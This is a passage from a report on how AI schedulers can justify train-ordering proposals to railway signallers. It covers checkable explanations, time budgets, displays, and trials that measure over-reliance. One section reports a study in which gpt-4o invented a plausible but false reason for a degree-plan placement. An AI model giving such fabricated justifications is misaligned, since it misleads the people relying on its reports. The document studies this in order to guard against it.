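Large language models could let signallers ask questions in their own words. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), the language model turns a question into a small change to an existing mathematical model. A solver, which still makes the plan, calculates the result, and the language model puts it into plain language.

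Language models are less dependable when they write the schedule themselves. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems written in ordinary language, without letting them use a solver. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a schedule that obeyed the rules in 55.9% of cases, and the next best in 29.5%. On job-shop problems, which are the closest to train scheduling, GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 96% of the easy ones and all of the others. But changing the wording or order of the same constraints affected the models' results, which is a problem for signallers because their plan should not depend on the order in which the trains are listed.

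Translating the question can also go wrong. OptiChat has a language model write new code for "why not" questions, because users can propose almost anything. Its developers found that the most error-prone step in interpreting a request was choosing the right item in the optimization model, such as the right parameter. On a railway, this kind of error could mean changing the order of the wrong train. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes limiting the language model to a small edit of an optimization model that has already passed verification, but does not test the idea.

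Some questions are ambiguous even to people. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), people preparing a test initially disagreed about 179 questions on business data, mostly because of the wording. "What if 1A is two minutes late?" has the same problem. It could mean two minutes later than forecast, so that 1A reaches the junction at 10:04, or two minutes later than timetabled, so that 1A clears at 10:02, three minutes earlier than the proposal allows. The software should show its interpretation before solving, for example "1A reaches the junction at 10:04".

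The other risk is in putting the result into words. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, gave the language model gpt-4o a university degree plan and asked why a programming course was not in semester 3. gpt-4o's answer was that moving the course there would break the prerequisites for later courses, although the move would have been equally good. The question implied that there was a reason for the course's placement, and gpt-4o generated a plausible one.

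If a signaller asked why 2B was not going first when both orders caused ten minutes of delay, an answer about platform availability would sound right but be false. X-MILP avoids this mistake because it finds no conflicting constraints when the alternative is equally good.

The researchers then gave gpt-4o the conflicting constraints that X-MILP had found. When the constraints came as a plain list, the model's explanations included 64% of the reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. Adding the links between constraints raised these figures to 84% and 85%. Explanations with fewer than five reasons were complete either way. Newer language models would probably omit less, but even the better explanations left out about one reason in six. They were also hard to read, and by a standard formula's estimate required about 16 years of education for project schedules and 21 for degree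 plans. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users.

Evidence from transport control rooms is thin. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, reviewed 127 reports on language models in road transport and urban transit. Ninety-seven described tests on stored data or in simulation, one described a limited live pilot, and none documented sustained routine use.

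### Tying each sentence to a value

A railway can avoid fluent but false reasons by allowing only sentences that a checker can confirm. A program fills in the trains, times and totals. The language model may choose which sentences answer the question but may not write new ones.

| Sentence | Value behind it | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| With 1A first, the total delay is nine minutes. | The lateness of each train | Add 5 and 4 |
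| With 2B first, the total delay is at least ten minutes. | The earliest time 1A can clear | Add six minutes and three minutes to 10:01, then compare with 10:00 |
| 2B waits four minutes for 1A. | The arrow from "1A leaves" to "2B enters" | Subtract 10:01 from 10:05 |
| 2B should go first if 1A arrives after 10:02:30. | The threshold | Recalculate both totals with 1A arriving at 10:02:29 and 10:02:31 |

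Two recalculations are enough to check the last sentence because both totals change in a straight line between the forecast and the threshold. In a larger plan, the order might reverse more than once, so the checker would need to test more times.

Stated causes need checking, just as numbers do. "2B waits because 1A is using platform 2" is acceptable if 1A holds the platform until 2B enters and 2B could otherwise have entered earlier. "2B waits because expresses have priority" is acceptable only if the scheduler applied such a rule. The program should leave out any sentence for which the checker finds no value.

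True sentences can mislead if others are left out. "Sending 2B first would make the express ten minutes late" is correct, but it leaves out that the proposal delays 2B by four minutes and that the margin is half a minute. The program should always include the change for each affected train and the condition that would reverse the order, whichever other sentences the language model selects. If the two plans are equally good, the program should use a fixed sentence saying so and not ask the language model for a reason.

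## Presenting the justification in the time available

Whoever must act on a proposal needs time to check all the evidence for it first. *Machine learning based decision-support for train traffic disturbance management* (Josyula, 2024) gives one minute as an example of how long Swedish dispatchers may have to compare alternatives during a disturbance. They have no practical tool that shows the alternatives in real time, so they often follow national guidelines and give priority to trains that are still on time. At the invented station, that rule would send 2B first, because 1A is already late, and would cause a minute more delay than the proposal.

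### A time budget for 1A and 2B

To send 1A first, the signaller has to take 2B out of ARS before ARS requests 2B's route. In the blocking-time example, a train's route had to be requested 70 seconds before the train reached the section. If the same figure applies here, ARS will request 2B's route at 09:59:50, since 2B can reach the junction at 10:01. That is a minute before 1A's own route is due.

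The budget below uses ADA-PMB's 60-second limit for the solver. It is illustrative, and its other durations are invented.

| Step | Seconds | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The solver works from a snapshot taken at 09:58:00 | 60 | 09:59:00 |
| The program updates the plan and runs the checker | 5 | 09:59:05 |
| The signaller reads the proposal and its justification | 15 | 09:59:20 |
| The signaller settles the items left to a person | 20 | 09:59:40 |
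| The signaller accepts and the program checks again | 5 | 09:59:45 |
| Margin | 5 | 09:59:50 |

Twenty seconds is too short for a telephone call to a driver. But any plan for this station depends on whether the failed train will move and when 1A will arrive, so the software can display both questions at 09:58, while the solver is still running. This gives the signaller about another minute to answer them.

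Taking 2B out of ARS also gives the signaller more time to decide, because it does not commit them to either order. If they decide at 10:00:20 to send 1A first, the wait has added no delay. If they decide to send 2B first, 2B enters 30 seconds late and holds up 1A by the same amount, so the total delay rises from 10 minutes to 11.

A scheduler can give signallers more time by making its proposals earlier, but the forecasts behind them are then less certain. *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks*, by Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues, cites Italian experts who said that operators usually consider only about the 30 minutes after a conflict, because each additional affected train makes the situation harder to follow.

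### ADA-PMB's window and the telephone

DB InfraGO's dispatchers see ADA-PMB's recommendations in a separate window beside the main control system. According to German Data Science Days' *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), a set of Deutsche Bahn slides, each recommendation shows the trains, their delays and the time left to contact the signaller. The dispatcher then searches for the train numbers on the main screen to find the situation. If the recommendation seems reasonable, the dispatcher telephones the local signaller with instructions.

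Zieger and Richta call this procedure unsatisfactory. They say it leads staff to leave recommendations unused, especially under great stress when there are many conflicts and good advice would be most useful. In the budget above, only 45 seconds remain once the proposal appears. If finding the trains takes 15 seconds and the call takes 30, no time is left to check the proposal.

The extra window adds to a problem that Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004) found in *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*: dispatchers often had to work with many separate information systems and seldom had a complete picture of the traffic.

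DB InfraGO plans to put the recommendations into a new main control system called PRISMA. In Zieger and Richta's example, a warning symbol appears at a station where a faster train, three minutes late, is catching up with one that is on time. The dispatcher clicks the symbol, sees a recommendation to let the faster train overtake, and accepts or rejects it. If the dispatcher accepts, the recommendation appears on the signaller's screen, and the signaller also accepts or rejects it. The two need to talk only if they disagree.

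This should save a lot of time, but the two people should not repeat each other's check. The dispatcher can judge whether 1A should go first, while the signaller is more likely to know whether the failed train is about to move. Each screen should therefore list the items its user can settle. The dispatcher also needs an earlier deadline than the signaller, because if the dispatcher accepts at 09:59:45, the signaller has five seconds and can do little except agree.

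A telephone call also lets the signaller mention something that nobody has entered in the system. The new screen needs an equally quick way to send such a fact back with a rejection.

### Train graphs and STEG

A train graph plots distance along a route against time and shows each train as a line. On single track, two lines that cross between passing places indicate a conflict. Josyula reports that dispatchers at the Malmö control centre reschedule trains with a pen on printed graphs. The centres at Boden, Stockholm and Norrköping have decision-support systems called STEG and MULTI-STEG, but dispatchers there still resolve conflicts themselves.

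STEG went into operation at Norrköping in April 2008, on part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden, according to Uppsala University's *STEG*. According to Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues (2010) in *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*, the controller changes a train's time or track by dragging its line on the graph. The program then calculates the effects on every train in the displayed area and period. The system carries out each part of the plan automatically when it falls due.

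With STEG, the person makes the plan and the program works out the consequences, while ADA-PMB makes the plan and the person judges it. A railway could combine the two by drawing the scheduler's proposal on a graph that the signaller can edit. If the signaller dragged 2B in front of 1A, the graph would show 1A clearing at 10:10 instead of 10:05, which would answer "why not 2B first?" without the signaller having to type the question.

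The graph is less useful inside a station. It shows positions along one line, so 1A on the main line and 2B on the branch would need separate graphs, and neither would show which platform a train uses. The pictures of occupied track described earlier are clearer for the junction.

### Visual analytics and what-if tools

Schlegel and colleagues worked with the Italian infrastructure manager, Rete Ferroviaria Italiana, whose operators already had a rule-based system that proposed which train should go first. Most did not use it because it gave no reasons. The researchers designed a replacement based on visual analytics, which combines automated analysis with interactive charts. When two trains conflict, a window opens with five linked views:

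- the decision tree that selected a prediction model, and the three inputs that matter most to that model
- bar charts of the predicted costs of each choice
- lines connecting each measure to the train it favours
- the two resulting schedules side by side, with the deviations shaded red
- earlier decisions in similar situations

The side-by-side schedules are the most useful view for checking a proposal, because they show what happens to each train. The decision tree is less clearly useful. In the researchers' worked example, the operator concludes from the tree and the main inputs that the model is correct, but neither can establish that. In a second example, the operator dislikes the inputs and switches to a different model, which favours the other train. Operators who can switch models could keep doing so until one gave the result they wanted.

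The European project AI4REALNET is developing similar tools for railways, power grids and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report to September 2025, describes "what-if" visual tools and an overview screen that combines AI recommendations with charts and performance measures. The project plans to evaluate its systems with 12 scenarios and 62 measures. Project members Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interface: those that explain the AI's advice, those that let people explore a problem, and those that require people to contribute. A signaller with a minute to spare mainly needs the last kind, because only a person can settle the questions that remain.

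Deutsche Bahn's KI Dispo, a separate tool for train operators' dispatchers, shows the simulated effects of an action up to an hour ahead. The effects that matter for 1A and 2B are over in about ten minutes, and showing a whole hour would make them hard to pick out among other trains.

### What to show first

The signaller should be able to stop reading at any point and still have seen the most important information. For 1A and 2B, the screen could look like this:

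| Order | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Action and deadline | 1A before 2B through platform 2. Take 2B out of ARS by 09:59:50. |
| Checked by the program | Routes available in this order, no conflict, no deadlock. Checked 09:59:05. |
| For you to confirm | Failed train stays in platform 1. 1A reaches the junction by 10:02:30. Making 2B four minutes late is acceptable. |
| Best alternative | 2B first: 1A 5 minutes later, 2B 4 earlier, total 1 minute worse. |
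| On request | Train graph, occupation table, control-table rows, other thresholds |

The first four rows contain fewer than 60 words, so someone reading four words a second would finish them within the budgeted 15 seconds. The action and deadline come first because the signaller needs them to judge whether there is time to consider the proposal. The program's checks take one line when they all pass. If one fails, the program should withhold the proposal, or show it as rejected with the reason.

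The items for the signaller come before the alternative because any of them could rule out the proposal. If the failed train is about to leave platform 1, comparing the two orders through platform 2 is a waste of time.

Josyula's sketch of a future display shows percentages instead, such as 64% confidence in sending train A first and 36% in sending train B first. The dispatcher chooses, and a separate algorithm turns the choice into an instruction, such as making train B wait 120 seconds at a station. The model learns from simulated disturbances in which a heuristic chose which train went first. A score of 64% is therefore at best an estimate of how often the heuristic would choose train A in similar cases. The dispatcher cannot tell from it how much delay is at stake or which fact to confirm, so the score should not replace a checked claim.

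### How much more to show

The experience in Italy is a good reason to show more than a bare recommendation. More detail also helps people notice what the program has missed. A signaller who sees a freight train waiting in a loop on a full train graph may remember that the train is too long for that loop, but a short list of checks would not remind them.

Comparing a proposed plan with alternatives can also help. In the ship-navigation study *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants generally found alternative manoeuvres with explanations useful, and one said the alternatives made it easier to accept a proposed manoeuvre. However, the study concludes that in simpler situations, showing what the system intends to do is often enough without explanations.

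The main argument against showing more is that reading it leaves less time for checking. Europe's Rail's *Requirements Specification for Automated Decisions and Decision Support for Traffic Management optimisation* (2025), which railways and suppliers agreed for demonstration systems, specifies only the minimum information a person needs to evaluate or process a conflict. After one audible alert, notifications should be mainly visual. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a similar display for air traffic controllers, showing each aircraft's planned path, the instructions ready to issue and any conflicts, with the reasoning behind a decision available on request. The researchers have built prototypes but have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

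A short display with detail on request is the better starting point, as long as the details people need most often are not hidden. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes a tool that advises bus supervisors when to hold a bus to even out the gaps in service. Each trip takes up one row, and selecting it opens a window with more detail. This includes the driver's relief and the scheduled recovery time at the end of the trip, because operations staff had said these affected their decisions. A railway could likewise ask its signallers which facts they want one click away.

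The first screen should show every assumption that could reverse the recommendation, even if the screen becomes crowded. If a proposal has too many of these assumptions for anyone to confirm before the deadline, the scheduler should look for a simpler plan or propose holding the trains.

### When a justification goes stale

ADA-PMB's adjustment after each run deals with changes that occur while the solver is running, but the situation can change again while the recommendation is on the screen. Suppose a new report at 09:59:30 shows that 1A is 40 seconds behind its forecast, past the 30-second threshold. A signaller who read the justification at 09:59:10 and accepts the recommendation at 09:59:40 would be choosing the worse order, although every sentence in the justification was true when they read it.

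Each proposal should therefore have an expiry time, after which nobody can accept it. For 1A and 2B, the latest possible expiry time is 09:59:50, but old data can justify an earlier one. If 1A stops just after reporting its position, its forecast becomes wrong by about a second for every second it stands still. Once the report is more than about 30 seconds old, 2B might therefore be the train that should go first. By that test, the snapshot from 09:58:00 was too old before the solver had finished.

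If a railway applied that worst case strictly, many close decisions would expire before anyone saw them. It is more practical to fetch new data when the signaller presses "accept" and run these checks:

1. Confirm that the signaller is accepting the latest version of the proposal.
2. Load the current train positions, track state, routes already set and restrictions from their original sources.
3. Replay the rest of the plan against the control table and recalculate the occupation table.
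4. Recalculate the total delay for the proposal and for the best alternative.
5. Carry out the first step if everything passes. Otherwise, withdraw the proposal and show what changed.

This takes much less work than solving the problem again, because the program tests only two plans. The time budget allows five seconds. Europe's Rail sets the same limit for a related task, in which an automated system must analyse the effects of a decision and request the movement.

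If 1A is only 10 seconds later than forecast, sending it first is still better, by 40 seconds instead of a minute. The signaller's acceptance can stand, with the new figure on the screen. If the other order is now better, the program must not replace the proposal just as the signaller presses the button, and the signaller must accept the new proposal separately.

One acceptance may cover several steps. A signaller who accepts this proposal also agrees to send 2B after 1A, but nobody can set 2B's route until 1A has left, so the program should repeat the check then. If a dispatcher and a signaller both have to accept, the program should run the check after each acceptance.

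### If nobody answers

Europe's Rail specifies two kinds of system, which differ in what happens when nobody responds. In decision support, a dispatcher accepts or rejects each proposal. For very short-term decisions, where people may not be able to react in time, an automated system acts unless somebody vetoes it. The railway can set the veto time anywhere from zero seconds to a few minutes. At zero, staff can intervene only after the system has acted.

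Europe's Rail limits these automated decisions to changing when a signal is set and how far a train may run. The law must allow them, and the system has to report what triggered each one and its predicted effect. Under those conditions, it can be reasonable for the system to carry out a routine choice if the signaller doesn't respond.

It is not reasonable for the proposal about 1A and 2B, which depends on facts that only a person can confirm. If nobody answers by 09:59:50, the proposal should lapse and ARS should continue with its existing instructions. 2B would then go first, and the total delay would be one minute longer than under the proposal. The screen should state this in advance, for example "No answer: 2B goes first", so that a signaller who is busy with something more urgent can ignore the proposal knowing the consequence.

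Failing to answer a proposal can have much worse consequences. In the deadlock variant, a proposal to hold 2B before it enters the single track would be useless if it lapsed and ARS let 2B through. The railway could authorise the program in advance to hold 2B at the last passing place until someone answers. Staff can release a waiting train in seconds, whereas undoing the deadlock means arranging for a train to reverse.

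The scheduler may also have no plan to offer, as when ADA-PMB's solver misses its 10% limit. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an assistant for power-grid operators that raises an alarm early when it has low confidence in its action. A railway scheduler could similarly warn at 09:58:45 that it might not have a plan in time, so that the signaller can start working on one.

### Recording why people reject proposals

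ADA-PMB's window has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for anonymous feedback. Anonymity probably makes people more candid, but a thumbs-down could mean that the train order was wrong or that the signaller's telephone was engaged, and engineers would need to respond differently to each.

A short list of reasons would be more useful:

- A fact is wrong or missing
- The plan has the wrong objective for this situation
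- There is too little time to carry it out
- Staff have already agreed another plan
- Other, or no reason given

The signaller should be able to reject the proposal first and choose a reason afterwards, so that filling in the form never delays a train. The software can record everything else, including the version of the proposal, the data used to produce it, when it appeared, and when the signaller answered it. It should record proposals that expire unanswered separately from rejections.

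Some reasons are immediately useful. For example, if the signaller marks "1A reaches the junction by 10:02:30" as wrong, the scheduler can prompt for a new time and solve again. The bus tool similarly recalculates its recommendations whenever a supervisor confirms a hold or changes the status of a trip.

Other reasons for rejection are useful only in bulk. Frequent complaints about missing facts at one station point to a gap in its data, and many late proposals suggest that the planning area is too large for the solver. If signallers often reject the objective, managers should review the weights. Engineers should also compare the rejected plan with what the trains actually did. The history view in Schlegel and colleagues' design helps by showing the predicted and actual results of past decisions, but nobody can observe how the rejected plan would have turned out.

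Josyula suggests that a model could keep learning dispatchers' preferences as they use it. This could capture unwritten local knowledge, but it could also teach the model people's habits under pressure. If dispatchers favour on-time trains because they have no time to compare alternatives, the model would learn to do the same. The blame attached to delays in Britain could distort the data similarly. Engineers should therefore review the recorded reasons before using them for training.

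Facts that signallers enter during a shift need an expiry time too. A note that platform 2 is closed should include who can confirm that it has reopened and when to ask them. Otherwise, the scheduler could keep avoiding the platform for hours after it reopens.

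## Testing whether signallers catch wrong proposals

To measure whether a justification helps signallers catch wrong proposals, researchers have to mix in proposals they know to be wrong and count how many the signallers stop. Records of rejected proposals are not enough, because they do not show how many wrong proposals signallers accepted.

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal, appropriate reliance, as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automatic system's output over evidence that contradicts it.

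### How signallers work with ARS

The most detailed field evidence concerns ARS. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four British signalling centres. All of them had used ARS for at least five years. The researchers made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, always in the late afternoon, and coded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

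| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% to 73% |
| Quiet time, such as conversation | 22% | 4% to 66% |
| Planning | 11.3% | 2.6% to 23.2% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% to 19% |
| Communicating about trains | 7.8% | 0.4% to 20.7% |

At one centre, signallers spent some of the remaining time watching level crossing cameras. Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently even when the traffic was nearly identical, so the differences seem to come largely from the individual signaller.

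The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at their workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, and that they trusted it. Lab studies had usually found that trust depends mainly on how reliable and competent the automation is, but in this study understanding separated the groups more clearly.

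This finding supports giving signallers reasons, but it does not show that reasons help them catch errors. The researchers did not judge whether each intervention was right, so signallers who rarely intervened may have had nothing to correct or may have missed errors. The researchers also had signallers rate their own understanding and did not test it. Signallers may have intervened less because they understood ARS, or they may have felt that they understood it because they seldom questioned it.

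Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to agree that, when they are unsure about an ARS decision, ARS is probably correct. This attitude is reasonable if ARS is usually right, but it could lead them to accept a wrong decision.

The statistics are fragile too. Comparing 19 statements across three activities makes 57 tests. Nine appeared significant, but about three would be expected to by chance. Most of the observations took place during normal running, and signallers strongly disagreed that ARS performs well in disruptions.

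ARS also follows fixed rules, which signallers can learn over the years. The International Railway Safety Council's *Optimising human AI performance by integrating human factors* (2026) warns that people find it harder to form an accurate mental model of an AI system that adapts. Signallers' experience with ARS may therefore poorly predict how well they would judge a learned scheduler.

### Three levels of automation during a platform closure

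*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, describes a simulator experiment that comes closer to the situation of 1A and 2B. Six experienced signallers from a London signal box ran the same half hour of traffic three times, once setting every route by hand, once using "auto-routes" that send each arriving train along a fixed path, and once using ARS. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to route trains around it.

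Every two minutes the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9. The simulator scored their performance against the timetable.

| Method | Workload before the closure | Workload after | Score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Workload was lowest throughout with ARS, but it also rose most steeply. Balfe and colleagues suggest this was because the signallers suddenly had to take in more information and become more involved. A scheduler's first proposal after a failure could therefore reach a signaller who is still working out what has happened.

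Performance also varied least between signallers when they used ARS, although average performance was not significantly better than with auto-routes. Signallers using ARS spent much more time placing reminders, so they were correcting or preventing some of its decisions.

The experiment cannot show how many bad decisions the signallers missed. The researchers did not measure how often ARS would have chosen wrongly after the closure, and the simulator gave only one score for the full half hour. The researchers also kept telephone calls to a minimum to avoid distorting the workload ratings. In a real disruption, signallers often learn from a call that a plan will not work.

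### What railway trials have left unmeasured

No published trial appears to have measured how often signallers catch wrong proposals from an AI scheduler. Existing railway projects mostly measure other things. CORDIS lists workload, trust and user experience among the human measures in AI4REALNET's test protocols, but its summary gives no result for catching errors. Europe's Rail reports that several demonstrators reduced dispatchers' workload and improved network performance, but a system could do both even if dispatchers accepted every proposal without reading it.

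The equipment for such a trial has existed for years. In *Dispatcher Reliability Analysis*, Belmonte, Boulanger and Schön (2009) designed an experiment that connects a train supervision system to a traffic simulator to collect data on human reliability. Until someone runs a comparable test with an AI scheduler, the evidence has to come from other kinds of research.

### Explanations that increase acceptance

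In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used car prices were reasonable. An AI system gave advice that was correct for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw a short explanation in ordinary language.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
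| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| All decisions correct | About 62% | About 65% |

Explanations improved overall accuracy because participants followed the advice more often and most of it was right. Explanations did not make participants better at rejecting wrong advice, and the small fall in how often they rejected it could be due to chance. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group, but would have caught no errors.

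The experiment also tested a form of transparency similar to a list of passed checks. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, as well as the combined advice. They followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). Participants treated agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate this.

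A signaller could make the same mistake with "no conflict, no deadlock". Those checks may be correct, but they don't show whether 1A is on time. If the whole proposal looks sound because it passed them, the signaller may skip confirming the facts that only a person can establish.

Expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors gave a wrong answer in 66.0% of cases, compared with 75.5% for other participants. Both groups made fewer errors on the same questions without AI suggestions. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

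### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Other experiments found that explanations reduced over-reliance. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), this happens only if the explanation makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The paper describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit.

For example, if a program draws a path through a maze instead of only naming the exit, a person can check the answer by seeing whether the path crosses a wall.

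Sources can help for the same reason. The same paper reports an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting incorrect ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that questions designed to make people reason about an answer can help them notice flawed claims. However, users may like methods that encourage deliberation less.

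Another approach is to give reasons why the advice might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model listed one or two such reasons for each option. Selectively showing these reasons reduced over-reliance, most of all when users' trust was high. The message "2B should go first if 1A arrives after 10:02:30" on a signaller's screen has a similar purpose and also gives the signaller a fact to check.

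### The review of 68 saliency-map studies

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected an AI system's answer. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps. Of the 47 that compared the maps with no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit, 29.8% found a harmful effect and 70.2% found no effect in at least one condition. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a single study could report all three results, and they do not show how large the effects were.

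The person's task explains part of the variation. Maps were most consistently useful for finding faults in an AI system, such as a classifier that relies on a caption instead of the object in the picture. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps rarely helped, and they helped only when the AI's answer was correct. Some maps led medical experts to diagnose problems in normal images.

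A signaller's task is more like classifying an image than finding faults in a classifier, so an attribution chart is unlikely to help signallers much in catching wrong proposals, though the comparison is loose. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople as participants, only 8.8% used experts in the relevant field, and none involved trains.

### Evidence from air traffic control

Air traffic control is the closest comparison, because controllers also keep moving vehicles apart under time pressure. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays with 21 participants, about half experts and half students near the end of their training. A program proposed how to steer aircraft out of a conflict. One display showed only the solution, another added a heat map of safe and dangerous paths, and the third, a storyboard, showed the steps,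 a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller waited.

Participants rated the solution easiest to understand when it was shown alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 4.56 alone for easy conflicts, 3.67 with the heat map and 3.56 with the storyboard. For hard conflicts, it scored 3.89 alone and 3.11 with either addition. Neither addition improved participants' ratings of how well they understood why the program had proposed the solution.

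These results show that more information can make advice harder to use, but the ratings do not measure whether anyone would have caught a dangerous solution. The ratings may also come from only some of the participants, since nearly all the averages are multiples of one ninth, as they would be with nine respondents.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from MAHALO, another European project. Changing how closely the advice matched air traffic controllers' own way of solving conflicts had a main effect on their responses, but changing how much the display revealed did not.

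In interviews about a hypothetical AI adviser, all eight licensed controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for explaining a decision to a supervisor. Controllers were less interested in explanations when the advice matched their own assessment. Skipping the explanation saves time if both are right, but a wrong proposal that matches the controller's first idea may get the least scrutiny. Railways should test that case separately.

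### Why the results differ

Two differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. One is whether the explanation gives participants a definite way to check the answer. They can check a line through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a car's mileage and condition do not settle whether its price is reasonable. Mishra and colleagues needed three experts to establish the right answers. Participants could read an explanation that was true in every detail and still not know whether the conclusion followed.

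The studies also differed in what they measured. Overall accuracy can rise because people catch more errors or because they accept more advice from a system that is usually right. If a study reports only total accuracy, agreement or satisfaction, greater over-reliance could therefore look like a success.

This favours a checkable justification over a general explanation, because the signaller can compare 1A's latest forecast with 10:02:30 in seconds and get a definite answer. But this prediction is based on other tasks. The checks that the program has already passed could make the signaller more likely to accept a proposal, as agreement did with the used cars, and only a trial can show which effect is stronger.

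### A trial with three displays

The trial should use a signalling simulator, the signallers' usual controls, and disruptions that signallers have faced. It should include telephone calls, which averaged 28 seconds in the observations of ARS. Each signaller would use all three displays, with different but equally difficult disruptions for each. The order of the displays would vary between signallers.

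| Display | What the signaller sees for 1A and 2B |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "1A before 2B through platform 2", with the deadline |
| Explanation | The same instruction, with the inputs that contributed most to it |
| Checkable justification | The same instruction, with the program's checks, the facts to confirm, the best alternative and the 10:02:30 threshold |

Signallers should handle some of the test disruptions without the scheduler, since wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. Before the test, experienced signallers who have not seen the scheduler's choice should decide which proposals are wrong.

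The same checker should run behind every display. Otherwise, errors caught by a program would be counted as caught by the signaller. The wrong proposals must then pass the checker, for instance because the decisive fact arrives by voice. They also need to include separate errors in each of the five claims in a justification.

| False claim | What the signaller can find out |
|---|---|
| The interlocking will accept each route | A technician phones to say that crossover 101 must stay normal, so 1A cannot reach platform 2 |
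| The plan has no conflict or deadlock | Control now wants 2C, in platform 2, to leave along the single-track branch where the plan has 2B waiting |
| The plan respects rules outside the interlocking | An electric train has replaced 1A's usual diesel, and platform 2 has no wire |
| The plan beats the alternatives | Control counts each minute of 2B's delay as two, which makes the totals 13 for the proposal and 10 for sending 2B first |
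| The data are current | 1A's driver reports a delay and will reach the junction at 10:04, which also makes the totals 13 and 10 |

The choice of errors could easily bias the trial in favour of the justification. If the justification's list includes "confirm when 1A will arrive" and every error concerns 1A's arrival, signallers will do well, but the result will not show how they handle an unexpected problem. Some errors should therefore be ones the list does not cover, and people who did not design the display should choose the errors. The trial also needs wrong proposals that look natural and good ones that look odd.

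### What to measure

A signaller who rejects everything catches every error, so the trial needs four measures together:

- the share of wrong proposals that the signaller stops before the first step is hard to reverse
- the share of good proposals that the signaller rejects
- the time from the proposal's appearance to the decision, including calls
- workload, which the signaller can rate every two minutes as in the ARS experiment

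In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an air traffic controller can accept, override or modify the AI's advice. A modified proposal should count as a catch only if the change removes the error. Researchers should also ask signallers afterwards why they rejected a proposal, because a signaller who rejects it for an unrelated reason has not noticed the error.

Tests should count unanswered proposals separately. If 1A is late, the default order, with 2B first, happens to be better, but a signaller who never saw the proposal has not caught its error.

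The railway then has to decide how many rejected good proposals it will accept for each error caught. Suppose 10 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, a missed error causes 20 minutes of delay, and rejecting a good proposal causes one minute. A display that helps signallers catch one more error saves 20 minutes, but if it also leads them to reject 20 more of the 990 good proposals, it adds 20 minutes back. Errors that affect safety should be left out of this calculation, since saving minutes of delay cannot make up for them.

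### How many cases are enough

Suppose signallers catch 40 of 50 wrong proposals, or 80%. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 67% to 89%.

Cases from one signaller are not fully independent, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are. With an invented value of 0.2 for *r*, the intervals would be:

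| Who supplies the 50 cases | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 signallers, one case each | 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 10 signallers, five each | 28 | 62% to 91% |
| Five signallers, ten each | 18 | 57% to 92% |

Comparing displays takes more cases. A trial needs just over 80 independent wrong proposals for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% in the share that signallers catch. Testing the same signallers on every display reduces this number somewhat, because each person can be compared with themselves. Measuring each of the five claims separately would increase it.

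Recruiting signallers may be the hardest part of the test. Balfe and colleagues could get only six for their simulator experiment because the signal box was short of staff. A railway could use trainees to find obvious faults in the displays, but should draw its conclusions only from a trial with qualified signallers.

### Why acceptance and trust are poor substitutes

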